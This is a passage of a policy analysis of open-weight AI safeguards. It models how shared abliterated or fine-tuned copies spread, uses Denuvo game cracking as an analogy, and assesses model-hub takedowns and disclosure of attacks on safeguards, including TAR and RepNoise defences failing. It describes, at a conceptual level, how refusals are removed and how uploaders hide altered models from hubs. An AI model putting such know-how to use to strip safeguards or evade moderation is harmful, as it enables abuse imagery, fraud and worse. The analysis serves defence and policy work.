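When someone shares a copy of a model with its safeguards removed, other attackers no longer need to know how to remove them, but most differences in their ability to cause harm remain. The copy doesn't supply materials, money, a place to work unobserved or laboratory skill. Hardly any of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial finished the core laboratory tasks, even with AI models that didn't refuse.

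The people who gain most from a shared copy of an altered model are therefore those who know how to cause harm but not how to remove safeguards. Ordinary refusals might hold back the radicalised microbiologist in Zhang's example, but a shared copy would let this person combine laboratory experience with a model that answers everything it can. A hobbyist who shares an altered model might thus contribute to a catastrophe that they could not have caused themselves.

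A break that nobody publishes has no such effect. A state that removes a safeguard for its own use has good reason to keep the method secret, since publishing it would help rivals and might alert defenders. A terrorist group would risk drawing attention to itself by publishing. Criminals seeking profit may sell access and keep the weights, which spreads the ability more slowly than free downloads do.

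### The most capable person willing to share

Suppose that a person would need time T to remove a safeguard alone, and that the first public break comes at time S. The safeguard holds that person back until

min(T, S)

that is, until whichever comes first. A casual user will never manage it alone, so only S matters. A well-resourced team may have such a short T that S makes no difference.

To keep holding back casual users, a safeguard has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result of breaking it. That person need not be the most capable attacker. If a state and a hobbyist can each defeat a safeguard in a week, but only the hobbyist uploads the result, casual users get everything the hobbyist recovered and nothing from the state.

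To meet the low-skill standard, a safeguard must therefore stop more than casual users who have the original model, but it doesn't have to stop a government. If it already withstands everyone who would share a model with the safeguard removed, strengthening it further helps only against people who would break it for their own use.

Many people are willing to share a way around ordinary refusals. Some are hobbyists, and Venice.ai paid for an uncensored model and then let others copy it. Volunteers made 73 repackaged versions of that model, according to 10a Labs. Some sharers, like the biology start-up in METR's example, would mean no harm.

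Undoing thorough data filtering and publishing the result takes two kinds of skill, so far fewer people may be able and willing to do both. Nobody has counted them, but only a few would be needed. Biddle and colleagues cited measurements of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, showing that a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files while many users downloaded without sharing anything.

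### The chance of a public break

If n people each have a chance p of breaking a safeguard and publishing the result in a given month, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds that month is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance stays the same every month, the average wait in months is 1 divided by that chance. The inputs in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured n or p for any safeguard.

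| Willing sharers | Chance for each per month | Chance of a public break per month | Average wait | Chance of no break after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hobbyists | 1% | 99.996% | 1 month | Almost nil |
| 10 specialists | 5% | 40% | 2.5 months | 0.2% |
| 2 specialists | 5% | 10% | 10 months | 29% |

If 1,000 hobbyists each have a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard in the first month, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Having two willing specialists instead of ten adds more than seven months to the average wait for a break. A few long waits pull up the average for two specialists, so the safeguard will often break sooner than the average suggests, and a break is more likely than not by the end of the seventh month.

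Commey uses a continuous version of the same calculation for a person with several independent routes to a substitute for a withheld model. Each route has a rate, and the average wait is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. Commey notes that assuming independence rules out events that affect every route at once (common shocks).

The hobbyists' near-certain success depends on each of them having an independent 1% chance of breaking the safeguard. A shared cause of failure could make the group much less likely to succeed. If the safeguard is beyond the ability of every hobbyist, for example, 1,000 of them will do no better than one.

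Suppose ten specialists attack a safeguard, and two cases are equally likely: none of them can break it, or each has a 10% chance of breaking it each month. Each specialist's average monthly chance is still 5%, but the safeguard now has about a 50% chance of lasting a year, compared with 0.2% in the table. In that situation, a developer would learn more from finding out whether the safeguard is breakable than from estimating how many people will try to break it.

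Sharing a method for breaking a safeguard improves many attackers' chances at once. If one of two specialists writes a tool that hobbyists can run, the safeguard moves from the bottom row of the table to the top one, or further, even if the specialist never alters the model in question.

### What a delay is worth

In the worked example based on Commey's equation, safeguards broke even at a deterrence share of about 33%, and the assumed share was a constant 62%. Suppose instead that the share is 62% until a public break and 20% afterwards, because some casual users don't find or use the altered copy. The 20% is another invented figure. If people use the model for 24 months and the break comes after T months, the average deterrence share is

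(0.62 × T + 0.20 × (24 − T)) / 24

Setting this equal to the break-even point of 0.33 and solving for T gives about 7.5 months. If someone breaks the safeguard sooner, the average is below 0.33 and the safeguard's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

With two willing specialists, the average deterrence share would be about 36% over the 24 months, counting the safeguard as effective through the month of the break. That is just enough to make the safeguard worthwhile on average, but in about half of the possible outcomes the break comes too early for it to be worthwhile. With ten specialists the average falls to 24%, and with 1,000 hobbyists it is 22%, hardly better than having no delay at all.

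The required delay depends heavily on how many people remain deterred after the break.

| Deterrence share after a public break | Delay needed over 24 months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 months |
| 10% | 11 months |
| 20% | 7.5 months |
| 30% | 2 months |

If the share stayed above 33% after the break, the safeguard would pay even if it failed on the first day. So a developer might get as much from making altered copies unattractive or hard to find as from making the weights harder to alter. (Efforts to slow the spread of copies are mostly up to the model hubs.)

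The calculation counts every month equally, whereas Commey discounts the future at 35% a year. With that discount, early months count for more, and a delay of about six months would be enough. Neither version suits catastrophic misuse well, because its harm doesn't arrive in steady monthly amounts. The value of a delay then depends largely on what defenders do in the meantime.

### Copy protection for games as a test

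Game publishers have faced a similar problem for decades. They sell the same protected program to many people, and one person who removes the protection can give the unprotected copy to everyone else.

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM*, revised in 2020, describes early software copy protection. (DRM, or digital rights management, is technology that controls how people use copyrighted material.) In the 1980s, software companies tied programs to a particular computer, for instance by marking part of the hard disk as faulty and hiding essential code there. Hobbyists used debugging tools to find and delete the checks, and competed to be first to put an unprotected version online. Even paying customers often preferred these versions because they were easier to back up and more reliable.

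Vendors generally stopped trying to protect mass-market software this way. Anderson gives several reasons, including that the protection annoyed customers and that some illegal copying created future buyers. Keeping essential code where the user couldn't copy it, in a separate device or later on the vendor's servers, worked better. A developer who did that with an AI model would have a closed model, so developers who want to release weights can't apply the main lesson of this history.

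Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, is a better test because its owner, Irdeto, kept trying to protect them. The table combines the chronology in Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* with later reports.

| Period | Who was breaking Denuvo | How long games stayed protected |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Several crackers | About a month |
| 2016–2017 | Several crackers, some close to giving up | About a year and a half for a new version, then hours |
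| 2018–2019 | Few people; one did much of the work | Weeks or months, then less |
| 2020–2025 | Apparently two, one after the other | Most games were never cracked |
| From December 2025 | Several groups using a published method | Hours for some major games |

In 2018, a 21-year-old known as Voksi spent two months studying one version of Denuvo, a commercial anti-tamper product for video games, and then defeated its successor too. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* credits him with much, if not most, of the work on cracking Denuvo up to then. He was open about his personal grudge against the technology. One capable person with an unusual motive was enough to break the product's protection for everyone.

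Denuvo's record from 2020 to 2025 fits the case of two willing specialists. Its protection lasted a long time, though any expert working on it had to choose which games to attack. The formula doesn't account for the fact that someone busy with one game has almost no chance of breaking another. If few people can defeat a safeguard, it is more likely to survive as the number of protected models grows.

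Then, in December 2025, a group called MKDev published and documented a new method. Earlier crackers had to find and disable Denuvo's checks inside each game, which could take months. The new method runs a program beneath Windows that intercepts the checks and returns false answers. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that these bypasses are much easier to develop and that pirated copies of major games began to appear within hours of release. Later in 2026, Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reported that every known Denuvo-protected PC game had a crack or a bypass, except for a few virtual-reality titles that lacked a proper release.

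Removing Denuvo completely was still slow. The cracker known as voices38 needed about a month for one new game, according to the Ukrainian report *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (InternetUA, 2026). The sudden collapse was therefore due more to a method that many people could use than to one very skilled person. The public tool for removing refusals similarly increased the number of uncensored models.

The number of willing sharers can also fall. In September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38, whose real name it didn't know, over cracks for at least 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) quotes voices38's response: "Everything will continue as normal." But *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that the group DenuvOwO, which had released many of the bypasses, announced its end soon afterwards. The timing suggests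 that the lawsuit against voices38 frightened the group.

### What an early crack costs a publisher

In a peer-reviewed study in *Entertainment Computing*, William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much games publishers gain when a crack is delayed. He examined 86 Denuvo-protected games sold on the PC games shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. TweakTown quotes him as saying that he exploited "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the date of a crack is mostly luck, differences in sales between games cracked early and late should reflect piracy rather than the quality of the games.

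Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20% of revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%. It puts the average loss at 19%. heise online's *Games* reports an average loss of 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%, and practically no effect from a crack after twelve weeks. The averages differ, but both summaries imply that a short delay saved most of the money.

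Volckmann didn't have sales figures and estimated them from user reviews and player numbers. Crackers may also target popular games first, in which case the crack dates aren't entirely random. Still, the estimates are evidence that a protection everyone expects to fail can be worth buying. Some publishers remove Denuvo themselves once the early sales are over.

### Where the comparison fails

A game earns most of its money soon after release, so protection that lasts six weeks covers the period when most sales happen. Misuse of an AI model has no such early peak. People kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 long after its release. A fraudster or stalker can start using an altered model at any time, so six weeks of protection would prevent only a small part of the harm.

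Irdeto can also respond to attacks. It told TorrentFreak it was preparing updated versions for games affected by the bypasses. Anyone who already has a working pirated copy can keep it, but new copies may be harder to break. The developer of an open-weight model can't respond this way once it has released the weights.

Volckmann's estimates measure how many pirates switch to the lawful alternative of buying the game. Someone who wants a model to make abuse imagery has no lawful alternative, and researchers don't know whether that person would give up or keep looking, so the deterrence share is unknown. Irdeto's lawyers could also invoke an American law against circumventing copy protection, but a developer whose licence lets people modify its model may have no equivalent claim.

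Losses from piracy grow with the number of copies, so a publisher can tolerate a few pirated copies. The same reasoning applies to fraud and harassment, but not to a mass-casualty attack, where a single recipient of the model could do most of the harm.

AI developers have one advantage over game publishers. A protected game contains the whole game, so a cracker only has to unlock it. Refusal training similarly leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, but if developers filter that knowledge out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model. The Denuvo record gives no indication of how long that would take.

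### Why a public copy does not reach everyone

Defenders of imperfect safeguards can reply that the deterrence share won't fall to zero after a break, because using a shared copy takes effort. A person has to know it exists, find it, trust it and run it. Data from 10a Labs give this some support. The number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the automated tool flooded Hugging Face with new models, and coincided with improvements in Ollama. Developers also concentrated on the models that were easiest to install, and one family accounted for 30% of the 1,643 applications.

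If ease of use matters that much, small obstacles must be holding some people back. The same data suggest that these obstacles are shrinking, since each application hides the installation from its users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found experienced forum users giving newcomers detailed instructions, scripts and tools for building uncensored chatbots. The 20% in the calculation could be about right for a newly altered model but too high a year later.

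Trust is an obstacle to sharing cracked games. To run the new Denuvo bypasses, players have to turn off important Windows security features, and a forum administrator quoted by TorrentFreak warned that a flaw in the bypass could give an intruder complete and undetectable access. Some people who package pirated games refused to distribute the bypasses until the makers dropped the most alarming requirements. Users of altered language models don't have to do anything comparable, because these models run on the same software as ordinary ones.

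Copies may also be worse than the originals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared ordinary and abliterated versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on economic bets. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own reasoning. Gemma became less confident overall, while Qwen became more confident. Fafuła ruled out weaker instruction-following as the cause.

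Someone relying on such a model for difficult laboratory work might be misled by its overly optimistic answers, although Fafuła didn't test that. A person who wants threatening messages or a fake profile would hardly notice the problem. Altered copies also don't always comply with harmful requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, uncensored models answered about 69% of harmful prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for ordinary models. Users can try another copy if one works badly, so poor quality probably protects best where it is hard to recognise, as in biology.

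Finally, people who want a new model's abilities have to wait for someone to break its safeguard, because an altered copy of last year's model doesn't have them. If users moved to a new model every six months, each safeguard would need to last only about two months to reach the break-even point. Even with ten willing specialists, the average deterrence share over six months would be about 37%, enough to break even. This assumes that the next model is equally well protected and that its users can't get what they want from the old one.

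But only altered weights become outdated in this way. A shared method may also work on the next model, and a shared dataset probably will. Releasing a new model barely delays the removal of ordinary refusals, since people publish abliterated versions of almost every popular model within days. Denuvo lasted longest when Irdeto had changed the protection enough that crackers had to work out a new attack. A developer who puts the same safeguard on every model loses that advantage, because whoever breaks the first one may have done most of the work of breaking the rest.

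## What takedowns by model hubs can achieve

Casual users who can't remove a safeguard themselves need a copy of the model from someone who has removed it, and they often get one from a model hub. By deleting these copies, hubs might make them harder for casual users to get. Even a modest effect would be useful, because the more of these users are still deterred after a safeguard is publicly broken, the less time it has to last before then to be worthwhile.

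### What the hubs ban and what they only label

Hugging Face and Civitai host models, while GitHub mainly hosts code. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 1,102 GitHub projects that used image models made for purposes that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Only six of these projects stored the model files on GitHub.

Hugging Face bans all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to the extract in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes another clause, requiring uploaders to first take steps to minimise the risk that a model could generate child abuse or pro-terror material. One of its headings suggests that this duty applies only to Australian users. Hugging Face can also act case by case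 against things its policy doesn't list.

Civitai has banned all models of real people since May 2025. Its announcement said it might allow them again if the industry finds a way to verify consent. GitHub's rule in *Synthetic media and AI tools* covers projects that are designed for or encourage making child abuse material, extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. GitHub judges each project in context, including its configuration, its marketing and the sites it links to.

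| Kind of model | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model without refusals | Allows; labels some | Seldom arises on an image site | Its rule on AI tools doesn't mention refusals |
| Image model of a real person | Bans sexual content made without consent; unclear on likeness alone | Bans | Bans projects meant for sexual images without consent |
| Model made for sexual images of children | Bans | Bans or restricts | Bans |

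The entry is unclear because sources disagree about Hugging Face's policy. Wang and colleagues count Hugging Face among the hubs that prohibit or restrict models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* finds nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids a model of someone's likeness, since users can choose not to make sexual images with it. Both readings are defensible, but under the second, an uploader can keep a model online by not mentioning what it is for.

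Hugging Face mostly does not take down language models that lack refusals. Of those that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified, 16.5% carried the label "Not For All Audiences", but anyone could still download the labelled models. About a year later, 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards, including 178 datasets made for this. Civitai, another model hub, keeps a compressed Qwen model on its Hugging Face page whose refusals were removed by abliteration.

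Uploaders can also restrict a model to registered users. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes five altered models that a researcher released this way. Hugging Face automatically approves every request and gives the researcher the requester's contact details, so the restriction creates a record of who downloads a model but doesn't stop any registered user from downloading it. It might still deter a group that fears being traced, although the group could register under a false name.

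Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face doesn't seem to have changed any of this. Nvidia signed it in September 2026, but The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. The content policy that ConductAtlas captured on 21 October was still dated 10 April 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the hub "will remain an open platform", according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). He was referring to serving the whole industry and not forcing developers to use Nvidia's technology, so the promise reveals little about how Nvidia would moderate altered models.

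### Why hubs tolerate models without refusals

A language model without refusals can still do almost everything the original could, and most of that is lawful. Researchers remove refusals to study how they work. Security teams need models that will read attack code, as Hugging Face's team did after the July 2026 break-in. Casper and colleagues count independent safety research among the main benefits of open weights, citing the work that followed DeepSeek R1 as an example.

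Some people also want these models for lawful sexual material. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) severely criticises Hugging Face for hosting tools that undress people in photographs, but it does not oppose pornography and accepts that AI-generated sexual content can be consensual. An image model built to show one actress in sexual positions is much harder to defend, because she has almost certainly not agreed to it and the model has few other uses.

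The argument for treating general-purpose models more strictly is that their purpose may become clear only when someone builds them into something else. Wang and colleagues describe ClawFans, a role-play program that combines an abliterated Qwen model for text with a sexual image generator. One of its characters is a 17-year-old girl. A hub that judged the Qwen model by the model's description would find no reason to remove it.

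The hubs also seem to have written their rules with images and propaganda in mind. If someone retrained a language model on hazardous biology and uploaded it, Hugging Face would probably have to rely on its power to act case by case. Its rules are therefore clearer about the misuse that concerns supporters of the low-skill standard than about the catastrophes that motivate the high-resource standard.

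### What happened after Civitai's removals

Civitai made the largest removal described here. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content featuring real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it. A month later it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that this would significantly hamper the creation of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

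Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, more than earlier data would suggest. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that about 15% of 221,304 add-on models collected from the site by January 2025, or some 33,000, imitated particular individuals. Uploaders may have added many more after that, or the two counts may be based on different definitions of such models.

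Civitai gave uploaders a short period of notice before deleting the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to copy them to Hugging Face. Some used a program that transferred files in batches. Users gave the copies names like "Test model" so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not turn them up. On a separate website, users could look up a deleted model and follow a link to the copy. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models this way.

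That is only about a tenth of the 50,000. The true share is probably higher, because people may have saved copies elsewhere or kept them privately. But most of the deleted models may also have become hard to get.

Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring what removals achieve. They searched eight hubs for models created up to May 2026, including CivArchive, a site that preserves models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 models they identified on CivArchive, 997 were still available after Civitai had removed them. This shows that deleted models can survive, but not how often they do, because an archive contains only the survivors. Cui and colleagues' finding about deleted models that survived through an archive has the same limitation.

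Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large number of its models appeared on CivArchive. They made up nearly half of the study's models created that month. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of hub. However, all the CivArchive models in the study were copies from other hubs, so a single bulk import by the archive could have produced the spike.

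The stricter rules had little effect on new uploads. In April, Civitai gained 451 of the models the study covers, and in May it gained 446. But the study's definition of harmful models is very broad and includes ordinary pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters. Only 935 of its 23,947 models imitated real people, so these totals can't show whether the ban on such models worked. Wang and colleagues also counted models, not abusive images or people who gave up trying to make them, and the effect of removals on misuse remains unmeasured.

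### How Hugging Face could find the copies

Hugging Face has sometimes been slow to enforce its rules. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some models for making sexual images without consent stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests. Others remained available after Hugging Face removed some of the offending models. Uploaders didn't always hide what they were sharing. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, with explicit file names.

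Faster removal might achieve a good deal, because relatively few accounts supply many of the copies. CivArchive uses Hugging Face as its main storage site for model files. Wang and colleagues traced 2,099 of its models to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which just 424 accounts had uploaded. Most of the repositories containing these files had no description, and two held the same 9,982 files. By closing a few hundred accounts, Hugging Face could break the download links for many models at once, at least until someone uploaded the files again.

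A hub could also search by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash, whatever their names. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they have banned. A small change to a file changes its hash, so a careful uploader could evade this check. But the archivists' website lets users look up a deleted model by its original hash, which works only if the copies are unchanged.

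A shared list would help because hubs that act separately are likely to miss some copies. If there are m copies of a model and each hub independently removes its copy with probability q, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − qᵐ

If each copy of a model has a 90% chance of being removed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 10% for one copy, 27% for three and 65% for ten. A copy on a site that refuses to remove anything will survive whatever the other hubs do. A shared takedown list would make hubs more likely to remove all the copies, provided that every host used it.

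### Pressure from payment companies and regulators

Payment companies can influence several hubs at once. After Civitai's ban, many of its users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art. In July 2025 Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It called the change temporary.

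Civitai later regained ordinary card payments on a version of its site called Civitai Green. Civitai attributes this to its moderation system, which let the payment companies see how much control it had over content. A hub can therefore have a commercial reason to moderate well. But payment companies can also push out lawful adult material they don't want to be associated with, and they have less influence over an archive that doesn't need card payments.

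Public officials have put pressure on Hugging Face. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), after Bouchaud and Semenzin published their findings in July 2026, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, a French police reporting service and the country's media regulator. A referral asks authorities to look into a complaint but does not itself require Hugging Face to remove anything.

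### Laws on images and laws on tools

Some laws cover abusive images, and others cover the tools for making them. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement applies more clearly to pictures in a gallery like Civitai's than to model weights, which contain no picture for a victim to report.

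The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would cover an add-on built for that purpose, but not a general-purpose image model merely because someone could misuse it.

The European Union's new ban applies from 2 December 2026. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers AI systems designed to create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this, and AI-generated child abuse material. The wider package containing the ban entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

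The ban targets developers of these systems and people who use them to make such images. Its requirements are less clear for a hub that only stores a model, or for one that also runs a tool someone else built. Regulators and courts will also have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard on an open-weight model. If they accept a filter that users can switch off, they will in effect adopt the low-skill standard, but few existing image models are likely to meet a requirement that safeguards survive fine-tuning.

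### Whom a takedown stops

Takedowns are most effective against casual users, especially those who rely on tools that the hub runs. Hugging Face hosts web applications called Spaces, where people can use a model in a browser without installing anything. Because Spaces run on Hugging Face's machines, the company could screen requests much as the developer of a closed model does.

Bouchaud and Semenzin found little sign of such screening. They used a language model to audit the source code of popular Spaces and found that only 3% checked the images or videos they produced, and none checked users' requests. The audit would have missed any checks outside the Spaces' own code, but the researchers also tested nine leading image-editing models with a plain request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied. They then set up their own Spaces, which recorded requests without producing images.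 These Spaces received 1,081 different requests in a week, 73% of them sexual.

Hugging Face sometimes intervenes. In one undated case, recorded in *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee posting as no-mad asked a Space's owner to add guardrails and warned that the company might otherwise take action. Closing an abusive Space would stop anyone who couldn't find or use another tool. But other services are available, and Wang and colleagues found two companies offering online access to 3,930 of the models in their study. Some of those models are lawful, and an order to remove a model from a hub wouldn't automatically apply to these companies.

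Takedowns delay hobbyists only slightly. If Hugging Face deleted an abliterated language model, a hobbyist could download the original and run a public abliteration tool on it. A hobbyist could also quickly replace a deleted add-on that depicts a celebrity. Hubs could delay hobbyists longer by also removing the tools, but that would obstruct researchers.

Takedowns could be more valuable when an altered model is difficult to make. A hobbyist probably couldn't restore the missing biology knowledge to a thoroughly filtered model, so if someone else had restored it, deleting the only public copy could put that knowledge out of the hobbyist's reach again. Data filtering and quick removal could therefore protect better together than separately. However, the hub would have to recognise the altered model to remove it quickly, which would be difficult if the uploader gave it a generic name and no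 description.

Skilled specialists can make their own copies, so a takedown doesn't prevent them from misusing a model. It can still make sharing less rewarding, because a specialist who wants an audience needs somewhere to publish. If that discouraged even a few of the people able to undo a difficult safeguard, it could delay the next public break. Nobody has measured whether deletions have this effect, and Civitai's users responded to deletions by organising to save the models.

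Takedowns hardly affect a well-resourced team, because it can alter the original model privately. If the team prefers someone else's altered copy, it needs to download the file only once. A hub would have to delete the copy first, and even a response within days might be too late.

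## Whether and how to publish attacks on safeguards

Hubs can delete altered models, but people will still know how to make them. Some of that knowledge comes from researchers who attack safeguards to test their strength and then publish the results. People who already have a model can use those results to remove its safeguards. But if researchers didn't publish, developers might trust safeguards that don't work and so release dangerous models.

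### Why the practice for software flaws fits badly

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program usually warns the company that sells it, gives the company time to prepare a fix (a patch), and then publishes. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long the researcher should wait. In the model, a planner acting for society sets the publication deadline, and the company decides when to release the patch. The company typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner shortens the deadline to hurry it. More time also doesn't always produce a better patch.

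This reasoning assumes that the company can issue a patch and that customers will install it. *Network Security*, another economic model of disclosure, starts from the problem that an update protects only the people who install it, while the announcement helps hackers identify the flaw. Customers have a reason to install a patch because it protects their own computers, but the person who would have to install a safer version of an open-weight model may be the one planning the misuse. Publishing an attack therefore helps attackers with every copy already downloaded, but helps developers only with models they haven't released yet.

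Commey gives a condition that makes the difference clearer. It concerns early access to AI models, but Commey notes that the problem has the same structure as the one Arora and colleagues studied. A head start for defenders is useful only if

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

Here T_P is the time defenders need to put protection in place, T_S is the time attackers need to find their own way, and τ is the delay before publication. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and attackers at a rate of λ, the chance that the defenders finish in time is

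μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

For a model that people have already downloaded, μ is zero because no patch will reach an attacker's copy. The chance is therefore also zero, however long the researcher waits, though waiting may still postpone some misuse.

Warning the developer privately before publishing an attack can still help protect its next model. Suppose the developer needs six months on average to build in a better safeguard, and others would take a year on average to discover the attack. Delaying publication by three months then gives the developer a 35% chance of finishing in time, and delaying by twelve months gives it a 63% chance. If others would discover the attack within a month on average, the chance is only about 14% with either delay. These inputs are invented, but they show that a private warning is worth much less when the attack is easy to find.

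### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns the AI field against borrowing its publication rules from software security. The paper responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics argued that malicious people could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their copy to show that holding it back was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several months.

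Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a short delay before publishing a flaw makes sense for software because companies can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. They contrast this with a 2003 paper on physical locks, which showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, one building at a time, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. Open-weight models are closer to the locks than to the software, and are arguably a worse case, because building owners want better locks but people who have downloaded a model may not want better safeguards.

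How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. For a typical attack on a safeguard, these are probably hobbyists and some specialists, since a well-resourced team could develop its own attack and a casual user couldn't apply one from a research paper.

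How much publishing an attack helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main examples were technologies like voice cloning, which exploits people's trust in a familiar voice on the telephone. A weak safeguard is easier to deal with, since a developer can at least train the next model differently. Shevlane and Dafoe also didn't count the wider benefits of open science, so even a finding that publication makes misuse worse wouldn't settle whether to publish.

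### The case for publishing everything

One argument for full publication is that false confidence is worse than a known weakness. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the tests of two published defences, TAR and RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their defences could withstand. For RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests towards random noise, they kept the original weights, code and settings and changed only the order of the training examples. At two of the settings, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence, and TAR had the same problem.

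Qi and colleagues warn that faulty tests can create a false sense of security and mislead policymakers and developers. This would be especially harmful for an open-weight model. A developer who trusted a defence like TAR might release a model with dangerous knowledge still in its weights, and couldn't recall it after learning that the defence didn't work.

Qi and colleagues want developers to say which attackers a safeguard stops, but don't insist that it stop everyone. They compare this to the rating of a household safe, which might certify that it can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer then knows the safe's limits. Published attacks make similar ratings possible for AI safeguards, and researchers need a fair amount of detail about the attacks to check the results. Because small changes to the test reversed the results, announcing that TAR had failed without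 giving details would have left readers unsure whether the defence or the new test was at fault.

The next argument is that attackers will discover the method anyway. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between software companies and a hacker, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for new flaws. Flaws in refusals are easy to search for. Kuo and colleagues tested two well-known attacks that need no training, using example prompts that anyone could download, and remarked that attackers would probably try these methods before fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported a similar weakness in the same year. Two papers are only weak evidence that criminals would have had the same idea, because researchers read each other's work, but the idea was an obvious one.

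Shevlane and Dafoe caution that this argument tends to focus on the most capable attackers, when many others have less talent and computing power. They also think a researcher deciding whether to publish shouldn't consider how likely another team is to publish the same thing. The researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because if everyone treats publication by somebody else as a reason to publish, somebody will publish.

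Attackers are also less likely to discover on their own how to undo data filtering than how to remove refusals, because restoring the missing knowledge takes some expertise in the subject. A researcher who published a complete recipe would give hobbyists something they probably couldn't have produced themselves.

The remaining argument is that defences improve when people can study how they fail. So far, there is better evidence that this improves tests than that it improves defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which builds on the work of Qi and colleagues, tracks a model's harmfulness and general ability as the attacker keeps training, whereas earlier tests often reported a single stopping point. The fifteen defences it examines still tend to erode as training continues. Kuo and colleagues designed a defence in response to a published attack, but it works only partially. Casper and colleagues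 nevertheless consider openness about research, methods and evaluations essential to making the field rigorous. That seems right, as developers can hardly fix weaknesses they don't know about.

### The case for holding back

A published attack method can help attackers in every tier below its author's. A researcher who publishes a working attack with all its materials may be the most capable person willing to share one. Unlike a criminal or a state, a researcher gains professionally from explaining the method clearly.

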